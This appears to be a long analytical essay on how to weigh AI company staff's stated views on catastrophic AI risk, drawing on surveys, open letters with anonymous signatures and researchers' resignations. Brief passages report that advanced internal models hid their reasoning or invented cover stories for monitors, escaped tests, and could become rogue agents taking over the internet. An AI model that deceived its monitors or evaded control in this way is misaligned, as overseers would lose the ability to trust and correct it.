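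Gladstone chose whom to talk to and what to quote. Harris said in GZERO's *Avoiding extinction* that conversations with friends at the companies had helped form his team's views before it won the contract. In a companion article, Perrigo (2024) reported that Mark Beall, one of the three authors, had left to start a political action committee for AI safety, which launched on the day the report became public. Gladstone also stood to gain from one of its recommendations, that the government spend heavily on educating officials about AI. Readers therefore can't treat the quoted staff as typical, though none of this means that Gladstone misquoted anyone.

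### The November 2026 Axios report

In *AI employees sound alarm* (November 24, 2026), Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, some of them outside the companies. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced hid their reasoning or made up a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

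By then the companies and their leaders were publicly saying some of the same things.

| Subject | Unnamed sources | Public statements |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | Control is falling further behind capability | Hubinger wrote in September that development was becoming too fast to keep safe |
| Holding back | Some want to stop releases or training | Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back; Altman praised a proposal for industry-wide limits |
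| Keeping models internal | Some see this as a solution | Anthropic said that it doesn't make a model safe |
| Executives | Some are out of touch and may put profit before safety | OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases |

Other insiders had spoken under their own names. Fortune (2026) reported that another serving Anthropic employee, besides Hubinger, had publicly confirmed some of Jacob Coxon's claims. Paul Christiano wrote that he expected humanity to lose control permanently if it built superintelligence without more robust alignment. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that he had just joined OpenAI's board.

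The last row shows the clearest difference. In both 2024 and 2026, insiders said publicly that AI might be catastrophic, while those who criticized their own bosses did so anonymously. This fits the earlier argument that working at an AI company distorts answers about the employer more than answers about AI. But the public and anonymous speakers were mostly different people, and reporters are more likely to seek and print complaints about executives than praise.

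Unnamed sources can establish that a view or dispute exists. If two dozen people describe the same argument inside a company, the argument is probably real, especially since reporters normally know who their sources are and can check where they work. Unnamed sources can also reveal specific facts, such as a failed safety test, that others can later confirm.

The employees' statements to Axios can't establish how common a view is. Suppose the two companies together employ 10,000 people, and 25 of them told Axios that they share the fear. This would prove that at least 0.25 percent of staff share it. The true figure could be 5 percent or 80 percent, and "many employees" is consistent with both. The sources also may not be independent, since 25 people who attended the same meeting could all repeat one colleague's warning. A source who wants to stop a release has the same reason to exaggerate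 as a survey respondent who wants to stop one.

Interviewers could make this evidence more useful by reporting how many employees they approached, how many declined, and how many disagreed with the main claim. They could also ask every source the same question near the end of the interview, such as "Should your company release its strongest current model?" If some sources have already answered it publicly, interviewers can compare each person's public and private answers and report how many gave different answers, without naming anyone.

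### Open-ended and prompted questions

Differences between surveys can look like evidence that researchers are hiding their views. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked respondents to name their biggest worry about AI, and only 3.4 percent of the 3,718 answers mentioned existential risk. Yet when AI Impacts asked researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording.

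| | University College London | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | June–July 2024 | October 2023 |
| People invited | 99,516 authors of AI-related papers | About 20,000 authors from six leading AI venues |
| Payment | None | $50 |
| What respondents gave | Their biggest worry, in their own words | A probability |
| What the result measures | How many people put existential risk first | How likely the middle respondent thinks it is |

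The same people could give both results without hiding anything. Suppose 100 researchers all think there is a 5 percent chance that AI causes extinction and a 90 percent chance that it floods the internet with false information. All 100 might write "misinformation" when asked for their biggest worry. No one would then mention existential risk in the open-ended survey, but the median estimate in the prompted survey would be 5 percent.

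The two figures measure different things. The 3 percent figure doesn't mean that only 3 percent of researchers worry about extinction, because the question allowed just one worry. The median of 5 percent also doesn't show that extinction is on most researchers' minds, since many may not have thought about it until AI Impacts asked.

The 3.4 percent also depends on how the London team sorted the answers. Another 4.0 percent fell under "alignment and control," 2.0 percent under "advanced AI," 1.6 percent under unspecified safety fears and 1.0 percent under human disempowerment. Counting all of these would raise the total to 12 percent, or less if some answers fell into several categories. Another coder might have chosen a different category for the answer "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety," which the team put in the general safety category.

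Answers to prompted questions can also depend on the format. Grace discusses an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events and asked for answers in the form "1 in X." She doubts that this explains her results, because someone who believes the risk is tiny would more naturally write 0 or 1 percent than 5, and many of her respondents gave more than 10 percent. Still, a change of format can apparently shift answers much more than anyone would expect fear of a manager to.

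Each team has criticized the other's work. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities treats researchers as forecasters and conceals how uncertain and varied their views are, and they note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. Grace answers that her survey had a much higher response rate, 15 percent against 4 percent. O'Donovan's team reports 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 responses it analyzed were 4.3 percent of the people invited. Most people invited to each survey did not respond, so the worst-case ranges are very wide for both.

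Karanam, who sorted most of the London survey's answers, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about the same share of respondents in industry and academia named existential risk. If company staff were hiding this fear, one might expect them to mention it less often than academics, but the shares could also match if company staff were more worried and hid part of it. Few of the respondents were likely to be safety researchers at frontier companies.

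Industry researchers did differ from others on the environment. About 2 percent of researchers at universities and research organizations named it as their main worry, compared with almost none of those at companies. Company staff may have been reluctant to criticize their employers' energy use, or people who worry about that energy use may avoid working for such companies.

To separate the effect of wording from the effect of an audience, a survey organizer can randomly divide respondents into four groups, give two groups the open-ended question and two the prompted one, and tell one group in each pair that their answers will appear with their names. If the named and anonymous groups answer the same question similarly, the gap between the two questions comes from the wording. The open-ended half would need a very large sample, because if the London figure held, only about 17 people in each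 group of 500 would mention existential risk.

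## Reading open letters that allow anonymous signatures

The surveys by the London team and AI Impacts were hard to compare because they used different questions. Open letters avoid this problem because every signer endorses the same text. When a letter allows anonymous signatures, readers can also compare how often people at different companies choose to withhold their names.

The list of signers, though, leaves out employees who disagree with the letter, those who never heard of it, and those who agree but are too scared to sign.

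### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They also warned that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They wanted the option to slow down later but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

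Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the employees' initiative, according to Allwork.Space's *More Than 1,100 Tech Workers Urge U.S. To Back Global Effort* (2026). Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, had coined the term "pacing," as she and two colleagues later wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni).

Two days after publication, Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) counted 1,273 "verified signatories." Proof of where someone works usually shows who they are, so the hidden signatures are probably confidential rather than strictly anonymous. The organizers knew who some of the hidden signatories were. An OpenAI employee known online as roon wrote that he had signed with his real name and that the organizers had replaced it with his pseudonym because they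 thought it was "cooler." Anyone in Ruth's position should ask what proof the organizers want, who will see it and when they will delete it.

*Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves the first-day list of 1,134 signers. A recount finds 267 anonymous entries, or 24 percent. To compare the number of signers with each company's size, the table also uses LinkedIn headcounts that Andrew Trask collected the same day and Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

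| Employer | Signers | Anonymous | Anonymous share of signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Named signers per 1,000 staff | Anonymous signers per 1,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35.1% | 10,219 | 12 | 7 |
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24.0% | 5,567 | 73 | 23 |
| Meta | 62 | 11 | 17.7% | – | – | – |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 17.6% | 10,473 | 26 | 6 |

The gap between Google and OpenAI is 17.5 percentage points. Its 95 percent confidence interval is

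0.175 ± 1.96 × √(0.351 × 0.649/191 + 0.176 × 0.824/330) = 0.175 ± 0.079,

or about 10 to 25 points. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. The formula assumes that each person decided independently, so if whole teams agreed to hide their names together, the real uncertainty is larger. Google's share also exceeds Anthropic's, by 3 to 19 points. Meta had too few signers for a precise figure, and its 11 out of 62 is compatible with anything from 10 to 29 percent.

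The company totals leave out three executives whom the site listed under Meta AI, Google DeepMind and the OpenAI Foundation, and at least six entries counted as named give only a single name or a pseudonym. Correcting for either changes the gap between Google and OpenAI by less than half a point.

The last two columns change the comparison more, because they adjust for company size. Relative to headcount, Google and OpenAI had almost the same number of anonymous signers, but OpenAI had twice as many named ones. Google's anonymous share is therefore high mainly because fewer people there were willing to give their names. Anthropic had by far the most anonymous signers for its size, although its anonymous share was lower than Google's. These rates are rough, because Trask's headcount for Google covers only DeepMind, while the signers include people from elsewhere in Google, such as its cloud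 business.

### Possible reasons for the gap

Google's staff may have been more afraid of their employer, though some clearly weren't. Swante Scholz of Google wrote under his own name, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics," which is more critical of an employer than most of the comments on the site. Fifteen of Google's 124 named signers (12 percent) left a comment, compared with 5 percent at OpenAI and Anthropic. Perhaps only the most committed people at Google gave their names, while those who were more nervous or less interested signed anonymously or didn't sign.

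Support from company leaders may also have made people feel safer giving their names. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. All four signers of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter who then worked at OpenAI hid their names, whereas 82 percent of OpenAI's signers gave theirs this time. But endorsement doesn't explain how the companies rank by share of named signers. Anthropic's chief executive and four of his cofounders signed, yet its signers hid their names more often than OpenAI's, whose chief executive isn't on the first day's list. Meta's chief scientist signed, but no official endorsement by Meta was reported, and its share of named signers was about the same as OpenAI's. The letter was also published with more than 1,100 signatures, so most people had probably signed before either company's endorsement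 was public, though they may have heard privately where their leaders stood.

A chief executive's signature can also put pressure on staff to sign. An Anthropic employee who thought the request was pointless might have added her name because her boss had, or because her whole team was signing. Named signatures are therefore weaker evidence of what staff privately believe when their company's leaders back the letter, even if nobody there is afraid.

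The effect of job type on anonymous signing is hard to test because the anonymous entries give no job titles. The named signers at all four companies include people outside research. Meta's include a network engineer and a content producer, yet its anonymous share was half of Google's. This is weak evidence against the idea that people in ordinary corporate jobs are much more likely to sign anonymously.

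Nationality might also affect who signs anonymously. An employee on a work visa may worry more about the US government than about her manager, particularly when the letter is addressed to that government. Christian Ryan of Anthropic wrote under his own name that he supported the effort "as a foreign national," so not every foreign employee felt the need to sign anonymously. The list doesn't record nationality or location, and readers can't guess either for anonymous signers.

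The list doesn't seem to be ordered by date of signing, so the anonymous people didn't necessarily sign late, even though nearly all of them are at the bottom. Prominent people come first. The five anonymous entries higher up have the same employers, in the same order, as the five anonymous comments, which suggests that the site moved commenters up.

Comparing copies of the list from different days would be a better test. Willison recorded 1,324 signers in early August, 190 more than on the first day. SmarterX lists Shane Legg, a cofounder of Google DeepMind, as a signer, but he wasn't on the first day's list. If Google employees who signed after Legg hid their names less often than earlier signers, that would be some evidence that his signature reassured them. It wouldn't be proof, because people who sign in the first week of publicity may differ from those whom a colleague approached beforehand.

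Finally, some people hide their names because they don't want strangers or journalists to contact them. If this motive is equally common everywhere, it can account for at most about 18 percent of signers at any company, because that is the total share who hid their names at OpenAI. About half of Google's 35 percent would still need another explanation. Fear of the employer is a reasonable candidate, but readers can't use the list to separate it from differences in who the organizers reached or in how enthusiastic they were.

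### Why a low share may not mean safety

OpenAI's 18 percent could mean that its staff felt safe, or that frightened people didn't sign at all. Suppose three companies each have 300 employees who agree with a letter. At the first, nobody is afraid, but 18 percent dislike publicity. At the second and third, 200 of the 300 are afraid of their employer, but only those at the second trust the organizers' promise of anonymity.

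| Company | Sign by name | Sign anonymously | Agree but don't sign | Anonymous share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fear | 246 | 54 | 0 | 18% |
| Fear, and no trust in the organizers | 82 | 18 | 200 | 18% |
| Fear, but trust in the organizers | 82 | 218 | 0 | 73% |

The first two companies have the same anonymous share, even though most supporters at the second are afraid. The last two have equally frightened staff but very different anonymous shares. A letter that protects its signers better may therefore make a company look more fearful, because people who would otherwise not have signed can now do so anonymously.

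In this example, the number of signers distinguishes the first company from the second only because we know how many people agree, which we usually don't for a real letter. About 10 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed by the evening of the first day, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI. That difference could come from fear, disagreement or recruitment. Mowshowitz thought the organizers had concentrated on senior people, since far more than 4 percent of the best-known researchers signed. He also noticed that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was conspicuously missing. A company with no signers has no anonymous share to compare, even if its staff are frightened.

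A survey could estimate how many employees agree with an open letter, including those who didn't sign it. Organizers could show employees the letter's request in an anonymous questionnaire and ask whether they agree, whether they signed, and if not, why. If 30 percent of staff at each of two companies agreed but one company had far fewer signers, the reasons employees gave would help to show whether fear was responsible.

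The share also describes only the moment when people signed. By autumn, 394 OpenAI employees had signed. OpenAI then fired three safety researchers, Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who were all on the July list under their own names. Korbak and colleagues wrote to the company's oversight bodies that the handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak." They didn't claim that OpenAI had fired them for signing. If they are right that people are afraid, a new letter might attract fewer OpenAI signers or more anonymous signatures, but the old list wouldn't change unless people asked the organizers to remove their names.

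### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Five months earlier, employees of Google and OpenAI had signed a more confrontational letter, "We Will Not Be Divided." The Pentagon wanted to use AI models in ways that Anthropic had refused to allow, and was negotiating with both companies. The signers urged their leaders to refuse as well, and not to let the government use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The organizers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 900 people had signed by March.

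The organizers verified that all signers were current employees, including those who withheld their names. They promised to delete anonymous signers' identifying details within 24 hours, and admitted that they couldn't rule out duplicates after that. The deletion rule is a good compromise, though signers have to trust the organizers for up to a day, while names can still be linked to signatures. Afterwards, no one could get these details from the organizers' records, even with a court order or by hacking, although copies may survive in backups or in the signer's own sent mail.

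Deletion means that someone could sign anonymously in the first week and again in the third. Suppose half of 400 Google signatures are anonymous. For the true anonymous share to be 35 percent, as in the July letter, 92 of those 200 signatures would have to be duplicates. A few careless or overenthusiastic people couldn't produce that many. A determined group might, but each member would have to prove her employment again every time she signed.

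Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported over 450 signers at an early stage, almost 400 of them from Google, and said that roughly half had withheld their names. It didn't say how many of the anonymous signers worked at each company. If there were 450 signers, with 400 from Google and 225 anonymous, then the anonymous share of Google's signers was between 44 percent (if all 50 OpenAI signers withheld their names) and 56 percent (if none did). OpenAI's share could have been anything from 0 to 100 percent, so these totals can't show which company's signers were more likely to withhold their names.

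| Google signers | February letter, early count | July letter, first day |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Almost 400 | 191 |
| Anonymous share | About 44–56% | 35% |
| Named signers | About 175–225 | 124 |

Google employees who signed were more likely to hide their names in February than in July, perhaps because confronting their employer and the Pentagon felt riskier than supporting a request that executives had also signed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was threatening to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, so signers had reason to fear the government as well as Google. Yet more Google employees gave their names to the February letter than to the milder July one. Many may have cared enough about military use to accept the risk, or the February organizers may have reached more of the company. The higher anonymous share in February therefore doesn't show that Google's staff were more timid.

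### What a mild text hides

The July organizers attracted so many signers partly by asking for little. Mowshowitz praised them for separating preparation from action, for using "pacing" instead of "pause" or "shutdown," and for not spelling out the danger of extinction. People could sign whether they thought a slowdown was urgent or would probably never be necessary. Ruth and her four colleagues, whose estimates ranged from 2 to 40 percent, could all sign this letter honestly, and a reader would learn almost nothing from their signatures about how much they differ.

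The comments varied widely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, expected good outcomes but took the risk of catastrophe seriously. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. At the other end, Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development." Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do."

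Those last two people gave their names. Only five of the 267 anonymous signers (2 percent) left a public comment, compared with 7 percent of the named signers. The anonymous signers may have feared that their writing style would identify them, or they may have cared less. One of the five, at Anthropic, described a debate inside the companies about whether AI would be advancing itself beyond human control "in two years or four." Another, at Meta, thought people had exaggerated the models' more advanced hacking abilities. Five comments are too few to generalize from, but they don't support the idea that people who hide their names hold the most extreme views.

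Nate Soares of MIRI criticized the letter clause by clause. He thought its opening, which said only that a good future was "not guaranteed," was far too gentle when experts disagreed about whether AI's chance of destroying civilization was 2 to 20 percent or more than 90 percent. He also suspected that "emerging risks" had two meanings, since readers could take it to mean models that escape from tests and hack companies, while signers could mean AI that replaces humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous but thought the organizers were right to choose it, because a blunter letter would have lost signers.

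The ambiguity can lead readers to overstate or understate signers' views. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that many of the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause," so not all signers should be counted as supporters of one. The moderate text also may not have expressed everything signers feared. Samuel Marks of Anthropic signed it in July, and by September Fortune was quoting him as saying that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior." Jacob Coxon also signed, about six weeks before he resigned in protest.

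John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Ruth may already suspect that most of her colleagues want a way to slow down. If a thousand people sign a public statement saying they want one, she also knows that her colleagues have seen it, and that they know she has. The February signers had a similar aim. They argued that the Pentagon could divide the companies only if employees didn't know where others stood.

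People therefore decide whether to sign partly for the effect it will have. This can still be honest, because a signer can sincerely support the request and also want others to see that she does. But someone may sign a text she finds much too weak in order to strengthen the movement, or refuse to sign one she fully agrees with because she dislikes where the movement is heading. Anonymous signatures also do less than named ones to create common knowledge. A Google employee who sees sixty-seven hidden names learns that she has allies at the company, but not whom to talk to.

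Organizers could learn much more by following the signature with a short, separate questionnaire. They could ask whether each person would also support a slowdown within a year if rival companies joined, or an immediate stop to training larger models, and whether they would sign each request by name. If 80 percent of a company's supporters of the slowdown would sign by name, but only 30 percent of its supporters of the stop would, the difference would show how much the company's public list understates its staff's support for stronger measures.

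## Weighing what researchers say after they leave

Jacob Coxon signed the July letter under his own name while he worked at Anthropic. Six weeks later he resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. The letter's text was fixed, so he couldn't have said more by signing it, and he may have become more worried over a summer in which AI models escaped from their tests. The difference between the two statements is therefore weak evidence that he was holding back in July.

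Most researchers who leave say nothing in public, and those who do speak may be influenced by a new employer, a large audience or a grudge. People often treat resignation statements as what insiders really think because a former manager has less power to punish the speaker.

### Questions to ask about each departure

A resignation statement usually mixes beliefs about AI, accusations against an employer and demands for policy. A reader should separate them and ask four questions about each claim:

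1. What did the person say about this before leaving?
2. What exactly did they say afterwards?
3. What changed in their freedom and incentives?
4. Do people who stayed confirm it?

The answers help show whether a view was already public, newly revealed (held earlier but kept private) or new. A reader needs evidence of what the researcher thought before leaving, such as an old message or a colleague's recollection, to call a view newly revealed. The researcher's own memory is weaker evidence because former employees, like the East Germans in Kuran's account, may prefer to say they had doubts all along.

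Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about the risks of AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, recalls that Hinton told The New York Times he had once thought general AI was decades away and now expected it sooner. Hinton said Google had acted responsibly, so he doesn't seem to have left with a grievance. Later that month, the heads of the leading AI companies signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. They agreed that the danger deserved attention, but the statement gave no probability or date.

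After Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." The American Bazaar quotes him as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time." He had jointly led a safety team, so he was well placed to know, but he was describing his own dispute, and he soon joined Anthropic, a rival. He later wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that nobody yet knew how to align models whose actions people can't understand, but that the problem looked solvable, so his criticism of OpenAI shouldn't be read as despair about the technical problem.

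Daniel Kokotajlo published forecasts of rapid AI progress before he joined OpenAI. He left in 2024, saying he had lost confidence in the company, and refused to sign its exit agreement. Four employees still at OpenAI anonymously signed the "Right to Warn" letter with him. They supported his call for freer criticism, but their signatures don't show whether they shared his opinion of OpenAI.

Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025. The American Bazaar reports that he complained in an internal message that the company had become more hesitant to publish research critical of AI. He was writing to colleagues, so he had less reason to perform for the public. His complaint is relevant to anyone who reads research by AI company staff, but we can't infer his p(doom) from it.

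Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter full of poetry. Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* reports that he described recurring pressure on employees to set aside their values, and wrote that the world was in peril not just from AI and bioweapons but from many connected crises. Without an example of the pressure, colleagues would find it hard to confirm or deny his account. His use of "peril" also doesn't show that he thought AI was likely to cause extinction.

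| Person | Already public | Newly revealed | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | – | Possibly some worries he had kept quiet for Google's sake | Human-level AI may come much sooner than he had thought |
| Leike | Aligning superhuman AI is an unsolved problem | A long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders, by his own account | – |
| Kokotajlo | AI may advance very quickly | – | Loss of confidence in OpenAI, at an uncertain date |
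| Cunningham | – | Frustration over what OpenAI would publish | – |
| Sharma | AI should support people's autonomy | Pressure to set aside values, by his own account | Unclear |

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first main stage of training an AI model. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On September 8, 2026, he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that he was leaving the industry.

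He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. He said OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes," while Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes his claim that the people developing AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade ends. He added that many executives and senior researchers tone this down for the press but express fear in private.

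That last claim is an accusation of preference falsification, or something close to it, from someone who said he had heard executives' private and public remarks. He named nobody in the passage, so outsiders can't compare the two.

In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would eventually force it to cut corners. He also thought the company's fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped justify pushing ahead. His charge of irresponsibility is therefore a judgment about taking part in the race at all, not a report of a concealed safety violation.

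Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees must stay six months before any equity vests. He left without any, and said he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He still had equity in OpenAI.

### The replies from current staff

Evan Hubinger replied about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post on X, and Samuel Marks replied about six hours after it, according to the timestamps encoded in the posts' ID numbers.

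Hubinger wrote that Coxon was "correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to find one. He clarified that he considered the risk from present models low, as Anthropic had said in its latest *Risk Report*, and was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* includes this clarification, but many accounts left it out.

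The two statements are consistent because they concern different systems. Hubinger's answer to a survey question about how dangerous AI is could sound either relaxed or alarmed if the question didn't specify present or future models.

Marks, who said he was writing in a personal capacity, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Lichtenberg reports that Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate." The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* adds that Julie Steele, who works on safety at OpenAI, also wrote in a personal capacity that the industry needed to slow down.

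These replies support some of Coxon's claims much better than others.

| Coxon's claim | What people still at the companies said |
|---|---|
| AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Hubinger gave more than 10%, but over the next ten years; Marks said it could happen within a few years |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | Hubinger said Anthropic was trying its best, though it had no plan for superintelligence |
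| OpenAI's staff haven't absorbed the stakes | Steele's reply suggests that at least one has |
| Executives sound calmer in the press than in private | Marks said senior staff worry more, but not that they mislead the press |
| The world may need a temporary ban on improving models | Steele wanted a slowdown, which is a milder request |

Anthropic's official response was more guarded. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that neither company immediately answered the Associated Press. An Anthropic spokesperson later told CNBC that the company had always been open about AI's enormous benefits and unprecedented risks and built models with some of the industry's strongest safeguards. That statement neither confirms nor disputes what Coxon said about private conversations.

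Dario Amodei, the chief executive, went further. On September 12 he published an essay calling for a slowdown and warning that swarms of rogue AI agents could take over the internet, perhaps within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him." The blogger paddo (2026) compared the two men's texts in *I Agree With Jacob* and found that they agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress."

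### What Hubinger and Marks had said before

Hubinger had shared his main concern with Anthropic staff and the public before Coxon resigned. In 2023 he argued that experts should say openly that AI could be catastrophic. He later published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a version of a document he had written for colleagues at the company. In it, he again distinguished present models, most of which he considered pretty well aligned, from the harder problem ahead. The essay doesn't show when he settled on "greater than 10 percent," so that number may have been new to the public.

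Anthropic's Amodei had already given a number of that size in 2025, when he told Axios there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly." That phrase covers more than extinction, so his estimate doesn't show that he was more pessimistic than Hubinger.

The evidence about Marks is more limited. He had signed the July letter, which didn't mention extinction. Hubinger thanked him, Benton and Leike, among others, for comments on the essay, but a person can comment on a draft without agreeing with it. Neither document shows that Marks had previously said in public that senior staff were more worried.

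Public estimates don't all fit Marks's claim. A copy of Wikipedia's p(doom) list at Sizzltek gives 0 to 10 percent for Benjamin Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, and above 80 percent for Paul Crowley, a computer scientist there. Two people's estimates can't refute a general tendency, and Marks was presumably thinking of private conversations. An anonymous survey could test the claim by asking respondents to place their seniority in one of two broad bands.

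Readers should also ask whether a company saw an employee's post before publication. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that he was speaking only for himself, but disclosed that he had shown the post to the communications staff of both organizations. He may have changed nothing, but someone who expects that review may write more cautiously from the start. Hubinger's 83 minutes left little time for a review, unless he already knew that Coxon was about to resign.

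### Why the people who speak aren't typical

Suppose an AI company has 1,000 staff, of whom 300 are alarmed about catastrophe and 700 are not. Over a year, 3 percent of the alarmed leave and speak publicly about the risk, compared with 0.1 percent of the others. The public would expect to hear from

300 × 0.03 = 9 alarmed people and 700 × 0.001 = 0.7 others.

In this example, about 93 percent of the people heard from (9/9.7) would be alarmed, compared with 30 percent of the staff, even if everyone were candid.

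The 93 percent figure is also nearly useless for working backwards to what the staff believe, because very different companies would produce similar figures.

| Alarmed staff out of 1,000 | Expected number who leave and speak | Alarmed share of those heard |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9 | 77% |
| 300 | 9.7 | 93% |
| 600 | 18.4 | 98% |

The number of people who speak varies more than the share of them who are alarmed. But a reader can estimate the staff's views from that share only by knowing how often alarmed and unalarmed employees leave and speak, and those rates can change after a scandal or a stock sale. If 1 percent of the unalarmed spoke instead of 0.1 percent, the alarmed share of speakers from the middle company would fall to 56 percent, even if nobody's views had changed.

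Someone who leaves satisfied has little reason to post a thread about it, and journalists have little reason to cover it. The replies are skewed in the same way, because an Anthropic employee who said Coxon had exaggerated might have looked like a spokesperson defending a share offering. Several staff agreed with him in public, but that doesn't show that most agreed in private. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought that a substantial group at the frontier companies shared Coxon's views, but wasn't sure it was a majority. He talks to people at these companies but hasn't surveyed them.

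Departures can also change the results of a survey of those who remain. Suppose a company has 300 alarmed staff and 700 others. Over two years, 30 percent of the alarmed staff leave, most of them quietly, along with 10 percent of the others. That leaves 210 alarmed staff and 630 others, so the alarmed share falls from 30 to 25 percent. Managers might conclude that people had become less worried, when the share fell because alarmed staff left at a higher rate. New hires could raise or lower the share.

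A survey organizer can reduce this problem by contacting everyone who left during a fixed period, including the majority who made no public statement. The organizer should ask them the same questions as current staff, and also whether concern about safety was a major reason for leaving, a minor one or not a reason. Comparing the answers of those who stayed quiet with those of the well-known leavers would show how unusual the well-known leavers are.

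A researcher who sincerely resigns over safety doesn't necessarily have a higher p(doom) than a colleague who stays. Hubinger gave a figure above 10 percent and stayed in his job. The Next Web's first article described the two men as reaching different decisions about the same argument, that a company worried about the danger should stay in the race because a less careful rival would otherwise win. Ruth could put the risk at 20 percent and stay because she thinks she can reduce it from inside, while a colleague who puts it at 10 percent could leave because he refuses to contribute to it.

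### Sacrifice, attention and grievance

A sacrifice is evidence that a person sincerely believes a claim if someone who didn't believe it would have been unwilling to make the sacrifice. Kokotajlo's sacrifice is strong evidence by this standard, because he could have signed the exit agreement, kept his equity without worry and said nothing.

Coxon's sacrifice is harder to value. He could have waited two more months, collected his first shares and then posted the same thread, so the fair measure of his sacrifice is what he would have earned by waiting. He did not give Axios an amount. His start date is also disputed. Paddo cites a report that he joined in July, and critics who say he was at the company for six weeks. In that case, his first shares would have been further away, and he would have given up less by leaving early. The accounts agree that he left before any of his Anthropic equity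 vested.

He kept his OpenAI equity, so he benefits financially if the industry succeeds. If his warning led governments to restrict both companies, he would probably lose money. He could gain if it hurt Anthropic and sent investors to OpenAI, but then he had little reason to write that OpenAI's staff understood the stakes less well. Axios pointed out that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly at Google, had worked for years and had presumably received their shares. Leaving therefore cost them less money, which doesn't mean they were insincere.

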